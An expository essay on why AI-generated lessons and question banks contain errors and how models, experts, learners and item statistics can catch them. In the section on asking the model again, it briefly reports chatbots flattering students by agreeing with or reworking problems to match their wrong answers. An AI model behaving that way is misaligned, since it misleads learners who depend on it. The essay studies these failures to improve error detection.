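Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

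More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of this similarity may come from mistakes in the test rather than in the models' answers. The 14,042 questions are the MMLU set, in which Gema and colleagues found many faulty questions. When the listed answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake, and more accurate models will do this more often.

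*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This suggests that disagreement among models is more useful for flagging questions to review than for choosing the answer by majority. If a publisher sent an expert every question on which any model disagreed with the key, a wrong key would be missed only when all 15 models gave that same wrong answer, which could happen on at most 1.6% of these questions. However, one weak model could cause hundreds of correct keys to be flagged.

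A second model will catch fewer errors if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions with four options each and marks the wrong answer as correct in 40 of them. A second model, which is right 90% of the time, answers all the questions, and the publisher investigates every answer that differs from the first model's. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the second would choose the same wrong option on about 3% of the 40 questions (10% × 1/3), so only one or two errors would go undetected.

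But the questions that the first model got wrong are probably hard for the second as well. If the second model gets half of those 40 wrong, and chooses the same wrong option as the first in 87% of those cases, the check will miss about 17 wrong keys. The second model is still 90% accurate overall, so you can't detect this problem from its average score.

Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model to mark others. The marking model passed wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. It also underrated more accurate ones, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A publisher that checks a new model's work with an older, cheaper one should therefore expect false alarms on the hardest questions. An editor who trusts those alarms could replace correct answers with wrong ones.

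*Too Consistent to Detect*, however, found that the errors one model repeats on every attempt often differ from another model's, and that adding evidence from a second model made these errors much easier to detect. This is compatible with the results from Kim and colleagues, who measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, because a second model can still be right on many questions that the first always gets wrong. A second model is probably a better check than asking the first model again, though a much weaker one than its accuracy suggests.

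A publisher can measure how often two models make the same mistakes in its own subject. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has two models answer each question five times and compares every answer from one with every answer from the other, making 25 pairs. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it then calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose the writing model gives the wrong answer B four times, the checking model gives it three times, and both are otherwise right. Twelve pairs share the wrong answer, and the two pairs in which both models are right are left out, so the score is 12 out of 23, or 52%. Two models that rarely fail on the same question will score low, even if they always give the same wrong answer when they do.

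### The AI Textbook Auditor

Romanian researchers Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues combined several of these methods in one tool, the AI Textbook Auditor. They tested it on two school textbooks in *Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). The tool splits a book into chapters and gives the text to two agents, which are language models with specific instructions. The factual agent picks out claims that it can verify. It searches the web for history, geography and literature, but relies on the model's own knowledge for technical subjects. The technical agent looks for faulty code, wrong definitions, mathematical mistakes and contradictions. A compiler would be more reliable for complete programs, but textbooks also contain fragments and pseudocode that a compiler can't handle.

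A third agent, the judge, reads the findings and rejects those that look like false alarms. For example, the agents may flag an array that starts at 1, although that is normal in the programming language Pascal. A person then goes through the remaining findings in a spreadsheet and ticks the correct ones.

On a 283-page computing textbook, the technical agent produced 56 findings, and an expert reviewed them all:

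| Kind of finding | Correct | Debatable | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Contradiction | 8 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| All others | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 35 | 13 | 8 | 56 |

Overall, 62.5% of the findings were correct. That is a good result for an editor, who can dismiss eight false alarms in a few minutes. But half of the correct findings were syntax errors, many of which a compiler could have caught. One loop, for example, set the letter l to zero and then counted with i. Of the other 38 findings, 17 (45%) were correct. AI-written code seldom contains such typing mistakes, so AI-written material might have almost none of the errors the tool is best at finding.

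The tool did find at least one very subtle error. The textbook defined a perfect number as one whose prime divisors add up to their product, and gave 6 as an example. A perfect number actually equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. The example seems to confirm the wrong definition because 1 × 2 × 3 is also 6, but the next perfect number, 28, does not fit that definition.

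The model also rated its confidence in each finding. The ratings averaged 0.62 for correct findings and 0.43 for wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped too much for the ratings to replace the expert.

The second book, on history and social sciences, yielded 72 findings, of which 49 concerned grammar and only five were factual errors. Those five included garbled names, such as "Bauting" for the Nobel laureate Frederick Banting. No expert validated these findings.

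Cristescu and colleagues did not measure the tool's detection rate, so nobody knows how many errors remain in the computing book. The book contained about 50 errors if the tool catches 70% of them, but about 175 if it catches only 20%. The expert reviewed only what the tool had found, so her review can't show how many errors it missed.

The judge makes the problem worse because it may reject real errors, and the tool doesn't show the expert what the judge rejected. If the agents had found 50 real errors and the judge had thrown out 15, the expert would have seen the same 35. A simple improvement would be to save the rejected findings and have the expert read a random sample.

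Planting known errors in the material could show what share of them the whole tool, including the judge, detects. Yang and Li's method of requesting a specific kind of error could produce them quickly, but a person would have to check each one, since many drafts did not contain the requested kind of error even when GPT-5 had the correct answer.

### Combining software and experts

Suppose a bank of 10,000 questions contains 100 wrong ones. Software flags 70 of them, along with 495 (5%) of the 9,900 correct questions. An expert reads all 565 flagged questions, which takes about 19 hours, and confirms 56 of the 70 errors. The publisher fixes those 56. Of the 44 wrong questions that remain, the expert read and passed 14, and she never saw the other 30 because the software didn't flag them.

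An expert who never missed an error would catch the 14 but still leave 30 wrong questions in the bank, because she would read only the questions the software flags. The publisher can't see this from its records, which show 565 flags, 56 corrections and no known remaining errors.

To estimate how many errors remain in the 9,435 unflagged questions, an expert has to read a random sample of them. Only 30 are wrong, so the sample has to be large. If she catches 80% of the errors she reads, she would find none in a sample of 300 almost half the time. In a sample of 1,200, she would find about three. Scaling that up to all the unflagged questions and correcting for the errors she misses gives an estimate of about 30, though with wide uncertainty.

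When the expert reads only the questions the software flags, both checks have to succeed for an error to be caught. The software detects 70% of errors and the expert detects 80%, so the publisher should multiply these rates: 70% × 80% = 56%. Multiplying the miss rates, 30% and 20%, would suggest that only 6% of errors get past both checks. That would be true if their misses were unrelated and either check were enough to remove a question, as when the publisher discards every flagged question and the expert reads all the others.

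Multiplying the miss rates is also wrong when the checks share blind spots. The 30 errors that the software missed are probably harder than average, and some may reflect an outdated rule that the expert learned too. Suppose she catches 80% of the errors that the software flags but only 40% of those it misses:

| Procedure | Questions the expert reads | Wrong questions left if misses are unrelated | Wrong questions left with shared blind spots |
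|---|---|---|---|
| Read only flagged questions | 565 | 44 | 44 |
| Discard flagged questions and read the rest | 9,435 | 6 | 18 |
| Read everything | 10,000 | 20 | 32 |

Discarding flagged questions works surprisingly well, because the expert can't then mistakenly approve an error the software has already found. It also discards 495 good questions, but a model can replace them, provided the replacements go through the same checks. Reading the remaining 9,435 would still take about eight weeks.

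The share of errors that get past both the software and the expert is the software's miss rate multiplied by the expert's miss rate on the errors the software missed, which here is 30% × 60% = 18%. The expert's miss rate on those errors also affects the audit. If she catches only 40% of the errors among the unflagged questions but the publisher assumes 80%, the publisher will estimate from the audit that about 15 errors remain instead of 30.

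The publisher can get the right rate from seeded errors. It first runs them through the software, keeps the ones the software doesn't flag, and mixes those into the unflagged questions that the expert audits. The share she catches measures how well she finds errors that the software misses.

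## What learners can do to check what they are taught

Experts and software will miss some of the errors in any large question bank, and a personalised lesson may reach the learner without any review. The learner is then the last person who can catch an error. Schools often tell students to verify AI output without explaining how. A student could attempt the problem before reading the answer, re-derive a step, test a simple case, consult an independent source or ask the model again. These checks catch different errors, and some require knowledge that a beginner lacks.

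### Attempting the problem first

A student who writes down her own answer before looking at the AI's has something to compare it with. This adds little work, because she is supposed to be practising anyway.

In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, by Helal, Holthaus and colleagues, 77 primary school pupils in Hatfield, England, wrote down an answer to each maths question, then heard a robot read out an answer from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and rated whether it was right. They recognised 72% of the robot's wrong answers. They recognised 81% when their own answer was right and, according to the paper's counts, about 64% when it was wrong. When their own answer was wrong, some pupils may have rejected the robot's only because the two differed.

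Errors were unusually easy to catch in that classroom. Half of the robot's answers were wrong, and it apologised and gave the correct answer after each mistake, so the pupils soon had good reason to doubt it. The questions also came from the Year 3 curriculum, which the older pupils had already covered.

University students with a harder question did much worse. *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tested a GPT-4 tutor on 199 students in a databases course in spring 2024. Each student answered a question alone and could then revise it with the tutor's help. The tutor often explained this question badly. The average score fell by 0.10 out of 1, but the students' confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

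A beginner often has good reason to trust the tutor over herself. Suppose a quiz has 1,000 questions, the answer key is wrong on 40 of them, and a student gets 60% of the questions right on her own. She will disagree with the key on about 384 of the 960 questions where it is correct, and on between 24 and 40 of those where it is wrong. So when she and the key disagree, the key is wrong less than 10% of the time. For an expert who gets 98% of the questions right, the key is wrong in about two-thirds of disagreements.

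A beginner whose answer differs from the model's should recheck both. But if she makes the same mistake as the model, the answers will match and comparing them won't reveal the error. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, describe an exam at Georgia Tech that asked students to find the errors in ChatGPT's solution to a circuit problem. One student first solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and was unsure how to proceed.

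### Re-deriving a step

A student can check a worked solution by covering the next line, writing it herself and comparing the two. She needs only one rule at a time instead of having to solve the whole problem, and she may catch a bad step that leads to a correct answer, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

Learners can check whether the working uses everything in the question, even when they don't know the answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports a student's conversation with ChatGPT about counting the subsets that contain four elements of one set and two of another. The student noticed that the number 6 belonged to both sets and asked whether that affected the answer. ChatGPT agreed that it did and started again.

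Redoing a step doesn't expose an error when the learner believes the same wrong rule that appears in the model's answer. A student who doesn't know that multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it will also turn 12/x > 4 into 12 > 4x, and become more confident in the mistake. She would do better to name the rule behind the step and look up when it applies. This takes longer, but she might find the condition she was missing.

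### Testing a simple case

A formula should give the right result in a case where the student already knows what happens. *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) describes how students can set one quantity to an extremely large, extremely small or special value and compare the result with their physical intuition.

Suppose a lesson gives the acceleration of a block sliding down a frictionless slope as g cos θ, where g is the acceleration of a falling object and θ is the angle of the slope. On a level table, θ is 0 and cos θ is 1, so the block would accelerate sideways at g. The correct formula, g sin θ, gives zero. A student who knows no mechanics can still spot the error, because a block placed on a level table stays still.

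Checking the units is easier because the procedure is always the same. But it would not catch this error, because both formulas have the units of acceleration.

Even advanced students seldom make such checks unless asked. *A cross-context look at upper-division student difficulties with integration* (2019) describes interviews with five pairs of physics students. None spontaneously checked their final expression, but all five pairs could check the units when prompted. *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013) reports that 10% of 42 students made an error in one part of an exam question that a units check could have revealed, as did 33% of 40 students in another part. On a different exam, which required students to check the units of an expression, 80% of 71 did so correctly. The students or their examiners had written the physics in these studies,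 and students might be even less inclined to check a polished AI solution.

Choosing a useful case is harder than testing it. According to *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026), learners often choose cases that are permissible but uninformative. Positive values of x are an example for the inequality 12/x > 4.

A simple test could also have caught ChatGPT's error in the Georgia Tech circuit problem. Students had to choose two components, one of them on a switch, to cancel a load's reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing useful work), which varied between −36 and 60 units. ChatGPT's design cancelled it exactly at those two extremes but left up to 48 units uncancelled in between, and the solution included the claim that one "cannot do better". Cancelling exactly at −35 and 59 instead leaves at most 47, which disproves that claim. The best design cancels exactly at −12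 and 36 and leaves at most 24. A student could have shown that ChatGPT was wrong without finding the best design, but only if she had thought to try a slightly different one.

### Consulting an independent source

To decide whether to trust an unfamiliar website, professional fact-checkers open new tabs and find out what other sources say about the site and its claims, instead of studying the site closely. This is called lateral reading, and a beginner can do it without much knowledge of the subject.

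Students can learn lateral reading in a few lessons. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, had high school teachers in an urban district teach it in six one-hour lessons over three months. Their students improved significantly more at judging online content than students in matched classes. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, compared 136 students who learned lateral reading in a college civics course with 94 who took the ordinary course from the same instructors. Those who learned lateral reading were more likely to leave the page and to judge correctly whether information was trustworthy. They took the final test only about two weeks after their last practice, so the habit may have faded later.

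Pimentel's *Learning to evaluate sources of science (mis)information* (2023) is the study closest to science teaching. Three ninth-grade biology classes did 11 activities on judging online sources, and the 43 students with results improved on all three written tasks. Six students also thought aloud. One of them correctly identified an unreliable source before the activities, and five did so afterwards. But the tasks covered conflicts of interest, relevant expertise and agreement with scientific consensus. None of these trials tested whether students became better at finding a mistake in an explanation of science or mathematics, so there is no good evidence that the skill transfers.

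Checking the source probably won't help a student spot a wrong formula on a school worksheet, because she will find a school with qualified teachers and no motive to deceive her. Stanford reports that Jonathan Osborne, a science education researcher, thinks evaluating a source is often more important than evaluating the claim itself. That is sensible advice for judging a website that sells a miracle cure.

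Searching for other accounts of the claim should transfer better. The student who learned the false definition of a p-value could look up the term in a textbook or encyclopaedia. Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* is a lesson plan that teaches students to check a chatbot's claims by searching, though it is not a trial. A search is less useful for a worked solution that a model wrote for one student, because nobody else has published it. She would have to look up the rule behind each step.

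Looking things up also takes time, and people differ greatly in how often they do it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 adults six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. Some always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, rather than on each answer.

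Consulting another AI predicted higher accuracy in this experiment, but ordinary web searching did not. Because participants chose their own sources, those who consulted a second AI may already have been better at finding information. Checking everything would also be impractical, since research cited by Yazan and colleagues found claims worth checking in 88% of the statements made in information-seeking conversations.

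### Asking the same model again

Asking the model again takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the subject. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* collected comments from 63 computer engineering students on how they spot AI errors. Of the comments that mentioned verification, about 70% described using other sources and 30% going back to the same model.

If a model changes its answer when a learner repeats a question, that is a useful warning. HealthDay (2026) reports a study in which ChatGPT sometimes alternated between "true" and "false" when researchers repeated a question about a scientific claim. An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence of whether the model is right, because models repeat their systematic errors. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) found that students' wrong answers to physics questions varied more than models'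 did, so a few classmates who work separately may expose an error that the model makes every time.

Challenging the model is riskier than repeating the question, because the model may agree even when the learner is wrong. In another conversation from *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11, then apologised and agreed when the student asked whether it was 12.167, which was correct. But one of the engineering students had seen a model rework a problem to match the student's own wrong solution. A learner can instead start a new conversation and ask the question without hinting at an answer.

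Relying on AI to check things may also weaken a person's own judgement. MIT News describes research in which people who used AI to verify news became 15% worse at detecting fake news without it. People seemed to learn more from AI that asked questions than from AI that gave direct answers. The research was about news, not coursework, but a student who always asks a chatbot to check her algebra might get less practice at checking it herself.

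### Judging on request and noticing unprompted

Students can be quite good at judging AI solutions when someone asks them to. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students at Duke University four physics questions with solutions from GPT-5.1. The students had to accept or reject each solution without using AI, and two of the four were wrong.

| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
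|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics 2 | Correct | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Correct | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted 6 of 76 wrong solutions (7.9%) and rejected 16 of 76 correct ones (21.1%). They were therefore more accurate at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, although one passage of the paper states the reverse before a later passage gives it correctly. Neither rate is a reliable guide to other material, because there were only four questions and one of them accounts for 12 of the 16 correct solutions that students rejected.

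Students who used AI more often did worse (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.025, where ρ is a correlation that runs from −1 to 1). The score counted all four judgements, though Deutsch and Oca describe the result as lower accuracy at detecting hallucinations. Most mistakes were rejections of correct solutions, so heavy users were not necessarily more gullible. They may also have known less physics, which could be why they used AI more.

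Errors were easier to catch in the survey than in ordinary study because students were told to judge every solution, and all of them had taken or were taking a relevant course. Someone reading a lesson to learn what a p-value is has no such instruction and little knowledge to judge with. Stevens News reported that learners in the statistics chatbot experiment had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. The two studies covered different subjects and used different tasks, so the instruction to judge does not explain the whole gap, but the Duke result should not be used to predict how many errors students will notice while learning.

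If students judged every lesson as they judged the solutions in the Duke survey, they would reject a lot of correct material. At the survey's rates, if 40 of 1,000 solutions were wrong, students would reject about 37 of the wrong ones and 202 of the correct ones. They would then have to investigate those 202 false alarms or go without the correct solutions.

Checking may also be least common among the students who need it most. *Coordination Regimes in Student–GenAI Interaction* found that high achievers tended to delegate a task to AI and then verify the result, while low achievers tended to delegate and then retreat.

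### Warnings and shorter answers

Chatbot designers can try to make learners more careful. In the databases experiment, Bo and colleagues randomly assigned some students to see reminders in the tutor's replies, such as advice to double-check their analysis. After using the tutor, these students' scores fell by an average of 0.05 out of 1, compared with 0.14 for students who saw no reminders. The difference was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.06).

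Students who saw the reminders also wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they explained more of their own thinking. But some students did not want to be responsible for checking. One wished for a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". Bo and colleagues warn that the effect of disclaimers may wear off, and their experiment covered only one assignment.

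In their second study of learners using imperfect chatbots, Li and colleagues found that shorter replies helped learners detect faulty logic, presumably because there was less text to follow. But learners did not consult other resources more often, so a short reply with a false fact could still mislead them.

A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Li and colleagues suggest making such signals more credible and keeping learners engaged even if they stop using the chatbot. A learner who ignores everything a chatbot says avoids its errors but also misses its correct explanations.

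A warning on every reply can make a student more suspicious in general, but she can't use it to identify which reply is wrong. It would be more useful if the chatbot expressed doubt mostly when it was likely to be wrong. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people generally overestimate the accuracy of AI answers and that adding phrases that express uncertainty can help them judge that accuracy better. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm conversational style.

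### Lessons built on absurd maps

Some schools now teach AI literacy by showing students what chatbots get wrong. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press report from August, describes a training session for teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, who runs AI for Education, asked an AI tool for a map of the world. The map labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth". Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration as a way to stop children trusting these tools too much.

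The district's course for students also shows how a chatbot can invent studies for a research paper, and tells students to "always verify any factual information" they get from generative AI. Invented studies are a better example of a subtle error than the map, because a student has to search for them to discover that they don't exist.

The map may still be a good start for a child who thinks computers are never wrong, but it could also suggest that AI errors look strange. Many students already rely on strangeness to spot errors. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, slightly more than half of the useful comments described spotting errors by impression rather than by checking, often because an answer seemed illogical or unexpected. A student who relies on such impressions would have no reason to check the faulty solution of 12/x > 4.

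No published trial seems to have tested whether seeing absurd errors helps students find subtle ones. Indirect evidence suggests that being able to find obvious errors doesn't guarantee finding subtle ones. Talkington and Molzahn compared two Georgia Tech classes that had to find errors in ChatGPT's solutions to similar circuit problems. In 2023, GPT-4's solution had nearly a dozen significant errors, many of them obvious, and one value was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Of 28 students, 21 found all or nearly all of the errors. In 2025, the solution from o1, a later OpenAI model, had three subtler errors. Only 11 of 30 students found all three, and seven found none. The classes and problems differed, and neither class had been trained with absurd errors.

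General distrust does not seem to be enough either. Before the databases experiment, students rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at an average of only 3.15 out of 7, yet many still changed their answers on the tutor's bad advice. The searchers who practised finding one letter got better at finding that letter but not another, which suggests that students should practise on the kind of error they need to catch.

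Some newer teaching tools use plausible errors. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor with a mode that deliberately writes subtly flawed code for the student to review. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in which 115 children and teenagers built their own chatbots. If a student's design was vague or incoherent, the software secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong. Some younger students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what their makers intended. A child who thinks of trust this way could learn that AI makes mistakes without becoming more likely to check it. The research questions were about how students designed chatbots and did not cover how many errors they noticed.

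A proper trial would randomly assign classes to see an absurd map, practise on subtle errors or have an ordinary lesson. Some weeks later, the students would study material with a few planted errors, without a reminder to look for them. The researchers would count the errors students reported and the correct statements they wrongly flagged, then correct the material with the class. If the map only made students more suspicious, both counts would rise.

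### Checking what you do not yet know

Students have trouble reliably checking a lesson because they need much of the knowledge it is meant to teach. In an Education Week (2023) opinion piece, a member of the lateral reading research team calls it "hubris" to judge virology reports with knowledge from ninth-grade biology. The same difficulty arises when a lesson falsely defines a p-value as the probability that a drug does not work. A student could refute this by imagining that companies test 1,000 drugs and none of them works. Some will get a p-value of 0.03 by chance, and the probability that those drugs do not work is 100%, not 3%. But she can think of this example only if she knows that useless drugs sometimes get low p-values, which is most of what the lesson should have taught her.

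Checking can itself teach. Bo and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4's explanations improved learning, especially when students had attempted the problems first. *Sensemaking of physics equations* recommends asking why a relation holds and what it implies in a new situation while learning a formula, not just as a check at the end. For example, a student who sets θ = 0 in the correct formula for the sliding block finds no error but learns why a block on a level table stays still.

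How well learners can check what they are taught depends on the subject. In algebra, mechanics and programming, a beginner can often test an answer by substituting a number or running the code, which takes less knowledge than producing the answer. She cannot test the current dose of a drug or the legal temperature for hot food this way, so she has to rely on a source. In both cases, she also has to know which condition to look for. Teaching students to check is worthwhile because they learn from it even when the material is correct, but a publisher should not count on an individual learner to catch its mistakes. Pooling reports from many learners could make better use of the few who do catch them.

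Teachers can help by suggesting a test that a beginner wouldn't know to try, such as "try a negative value of x" for the inequality. Someone who knows the subject should choose the test, because a badly chosen one can make a wrong answer look right.

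## Finding and correcting errors after release

Once learners have used a question, its publisher can see how everyone answered and what some of them complained about, evidence that reviewers did not have before release. The answers can reveal a wrong answer key even when nobody complains.

### How answers expose a wrong key

Suppose eight students take a test that includes the inequality 12/x > 4, and the answer key wrongly gives x < 3.

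| Student | Score on the other 20 questions | Answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 < x < 3 | 0 |
| B | 17 | 0 < x < 3 | 0 |
| C | 16 | 0 < x < 3 | 0 |
| D | 15 | x < 3 | 1 |
| E | 11 | 0 < x < 3 | 0 |
| F | 10 | x < 3 | 1 |
| G | 9 | x < 3 | 1 |
| H | 8 | x > 3 | 0 |

The three students who got the mark average 11.3 on the other questions, while the whole class averages 13. That is suspicious, because students who get one question right usually do better on the rest of the test too. The item-total correlation measures this:

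r = (M₁ − M) / s × √(p / (1 − p))

M₁ is the average score of the students who got the mark, M is the average score of all students, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of students who got the mark. With the wrong key, r = (11.33 − 13) / 3.67 × √(0.375 / 0.625) = −0.35. With the right key, students A, B, C and E get the mark and r is +0.68.

*Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015) treats a correlation above 0.2 as satisfactory. A negative correlation suggests a faulty question or a wrong answer key. The total should exclude the question being tested, because every question correlates with itself. Including it here would raise r from −0.35 to −0.23, making the wrong key slightly harder to detect.

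Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that the correlation should be positive if a single ability governs the whole test and greater ability makes a correct answer to each question more likely. But real tests often measure several things, so a sound question about applying a principle may correlate poorly with a test that is mostly about remembering facts. An expert therefore still has to review the questions that the statistic flags.

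Truong and colleagues used a related statistic, based on how each question correlates with the others, to look for faulty questions in nine sets used to test AI models. Between 40 and 91 models answered each set. Experts read the 50 most suspicious questions in each set, and in the best case 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. One answer key implied that blood lactate falls during intense exercise. Some faults were in the marking software, which rejected "$7.00" when the key was "$7". No single statistic found all the faulty questions.

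A publisher could use this method by having dozens of models answer its questions before any learner sees them. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. But models tend to share mistakes, and if the strongest models all give the same wrong answer, an answer key with that error will look correct.

Small classes make the statistic unreliable. Zubairi, AlAhmadi and colleagues (2025), in *Effective use of Item Analysis to improve the Reliability and Validity*, examined eight paediatrics exams at a Saudi medical school, with an average of 36 students each. Of 800 questions, 28 had a negative correlation. With 36 students, a sound question whose true correlation is 0.2 will show a negative one roughly one time in nine, so some of the 28 may have been sound. The school's policy seems sensible: it drops all such questions from its bank but cancels only those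 with major flaws. Zubairi and colleagues do not say how many of the 28 had a wrong key.

### Trying out questions before they count

Testing bodies collect these statistics before a question can affect anyone's result, by including new questions in real exams without scoring them. ASWB's *The science of measuring competence fairly* describes American social work licensing exams with 150 scored questions and 20 unscored ones, each answered by hundreds of people before it can count. On the new American bar exam, 20 of the 120 standalone multiple-choice questions are unscored, and candidates are not told which, according to NCBE's *What are pretest questions?*. NBME (2026), which writes medical exams, also checks that its unscored questions distinguish between candidates with different levels of understanding.

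Questions that did well in a trial can still perform badly later. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* used medical questions that had all shown positive correlations in earlier use, but a few showed negative correlations this time.

California tried out only 35 of the 200 multiple-choice questions on its February 2025 bar exam before using them. A contractor had used AI to write 29 of the questions. California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 13 of those 29 (45%) later showed statistical problems, compared with 16% of the questions from the test company Kaplan and 15% of those from an older exam for law students. The problems included being too easy and failing to separate strong candidates from weak ones, so the 45% is not a rate of legal errors. The contractor also ran the statistical analysis,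 but it seems unlikely to have favoured its own questions, given how poorly they did.

AI-written questions can do better after careful review. In Ahmed, Kerr and O'Malley's *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* (2025), staff at the University of St Andrews screened 220 medical questions written by GPT-4 and rejected 31% of them. The researchers then put 50 of the accepted questions into practice exams with 50 written by people. For each question, they subtracted the success rate of the weakest 27% of students from that of the strongest 27%. No AI question scored below zero, and the averages did not differ significantly (0.24 for the AI questions and 0.28 for the human ones). But only 12 of the AI questions exceeded 0.3, the level an exam would normally need if it counted towards students' grades, compared with 24 of the human-written questions.

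A publisher could try out new questions in its practice quizzes in the same way. It would have to withhold the feedback until it had the statistics, because students could otherwise learn an error from a wrong answer key during the trial.

### When the lesson taught the same error

Item statistics assume that strong students know the right answer. If the lesson taught them the wrong one, they will give the wrong one.

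Suppose the eight students had studied the faulty solution of 12/x > 4. Students A, B, C and E, who learned the lesson well, answer x < 3. Students D, F and G, who paid less attention or learned the topic elsewhere, answer 0 < x < 3. With the wrong key, the correlation is now +0.68 and the question looks excellent. If the publisher corrects the key but not the lesson, the correlation falls to −0.35, and the software will flag the corrected question as faulty. An editor who trusts the flag might change the key back.

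The California exam shows that a question can perform well statistically even when its legal accuracy is in doubt. An expert found potential legal inaccuracies in six of the 200 questions, too late to change them. The statistical analysis had already excluded two of the six but would have let the other four count. Two of the six had been among the best performers in an earlier trial, and the State Bar had deliberately left those trial questions unedited to preserve their performance data. The auditor does not explain why the two did well. Perhaps strong candidates had learned the same inaccurate rule, or perhaps the inaccuracy did not affect which option looked best.

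Human-written textbooks have caused this problem on a much larger scale. In India's 2024 medical entrance exam, candidates submitted 13,373 challenges to the provisional answer key for one physics question. According to Careers360's *The physics problem*, the testing agency's experts then accepted two answers, because the old and new editions of a standard textbook differed. Of the 67 candidates with perfect scores, 44 had them only because of that decision. So most of the top scorers had given the old textbook's answer, and a statistic based on their responses would have supported it.

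The Supreme Court consulted three experts at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, who decided that only the other answer was correct. Rediff (2024) reported that more than 400,000 candidates who had followed the old textbook would lose five marks each.

To find an error that a lesson has taught, the publisher needs answers from people who did not take the lesson. It can compare these with answers from learners who took it and have similar total scores. Testing bodies use this method, called differential item functioning, to look for questions that are unfair to one sex or ethnic group. If 90% of the strong students who took the lesson choose x < 3, but only 20% of equally strong students from another course do, someone should reread the lesson. The method fails if the other course used the same model or the same outdated textbook.

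### How many learners it takes to report an error

Learners' answers provide little evidence of errors in a paragraph of explanation, so publishers depend mostly on reports to find them. In the statistics chatbot experiment, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. If N learners see the same error and each independently has that chance, the probability that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.85ᴺ. The table also includes a subtler error that only 1% of learners would report.

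| Learners who see the error | At least one report, at 15% each | At least one report, at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1% |
| 5 | 56% | 5% |
| 10 | 80% | 10% |
| 20 | 96% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The 15% column may be too optimistic because 15% is an average. If half of the errors have a 29% chance of being reported by each learner and the other half have a 1% chance, the average is still 15%. With 20 learners, the publisher would then hear about nearly all of the first half and 18% of the second, or 59% overall instead of 96%. It would need about 300 learners for a 95% chance of hearing about any one of the harder errors. If an error contradicts nothing that any of the learners know, the publisher won't hear about it from them, however many there are.

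Learners in the same class also tend to know the same things. In an extreme case, 15% of classes have covered the rule that exposes the error, and everyone in those classes reports it, while nobody in the other classes does. A class of 20 would then have a 15% chance of producing a report, the same as one student. Twenty learners from 20 different schools would be more likely to produce one. Students may also keep quiet because they assume somebody else has already reported the problem.

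### False alarms and personalised lessons

Reports take time to check. Suppose 20 learners each answer the same 1,000 questions, 40 of which are wrong. Each learner has a 15% chance of reporting each wrong question and a 1% chance of reporting each correct one. The publisher can expect reports on about 38 of the wrong questions and about 175 of the correct ones. Checking all 213 at two minutes each takes about seven hours.

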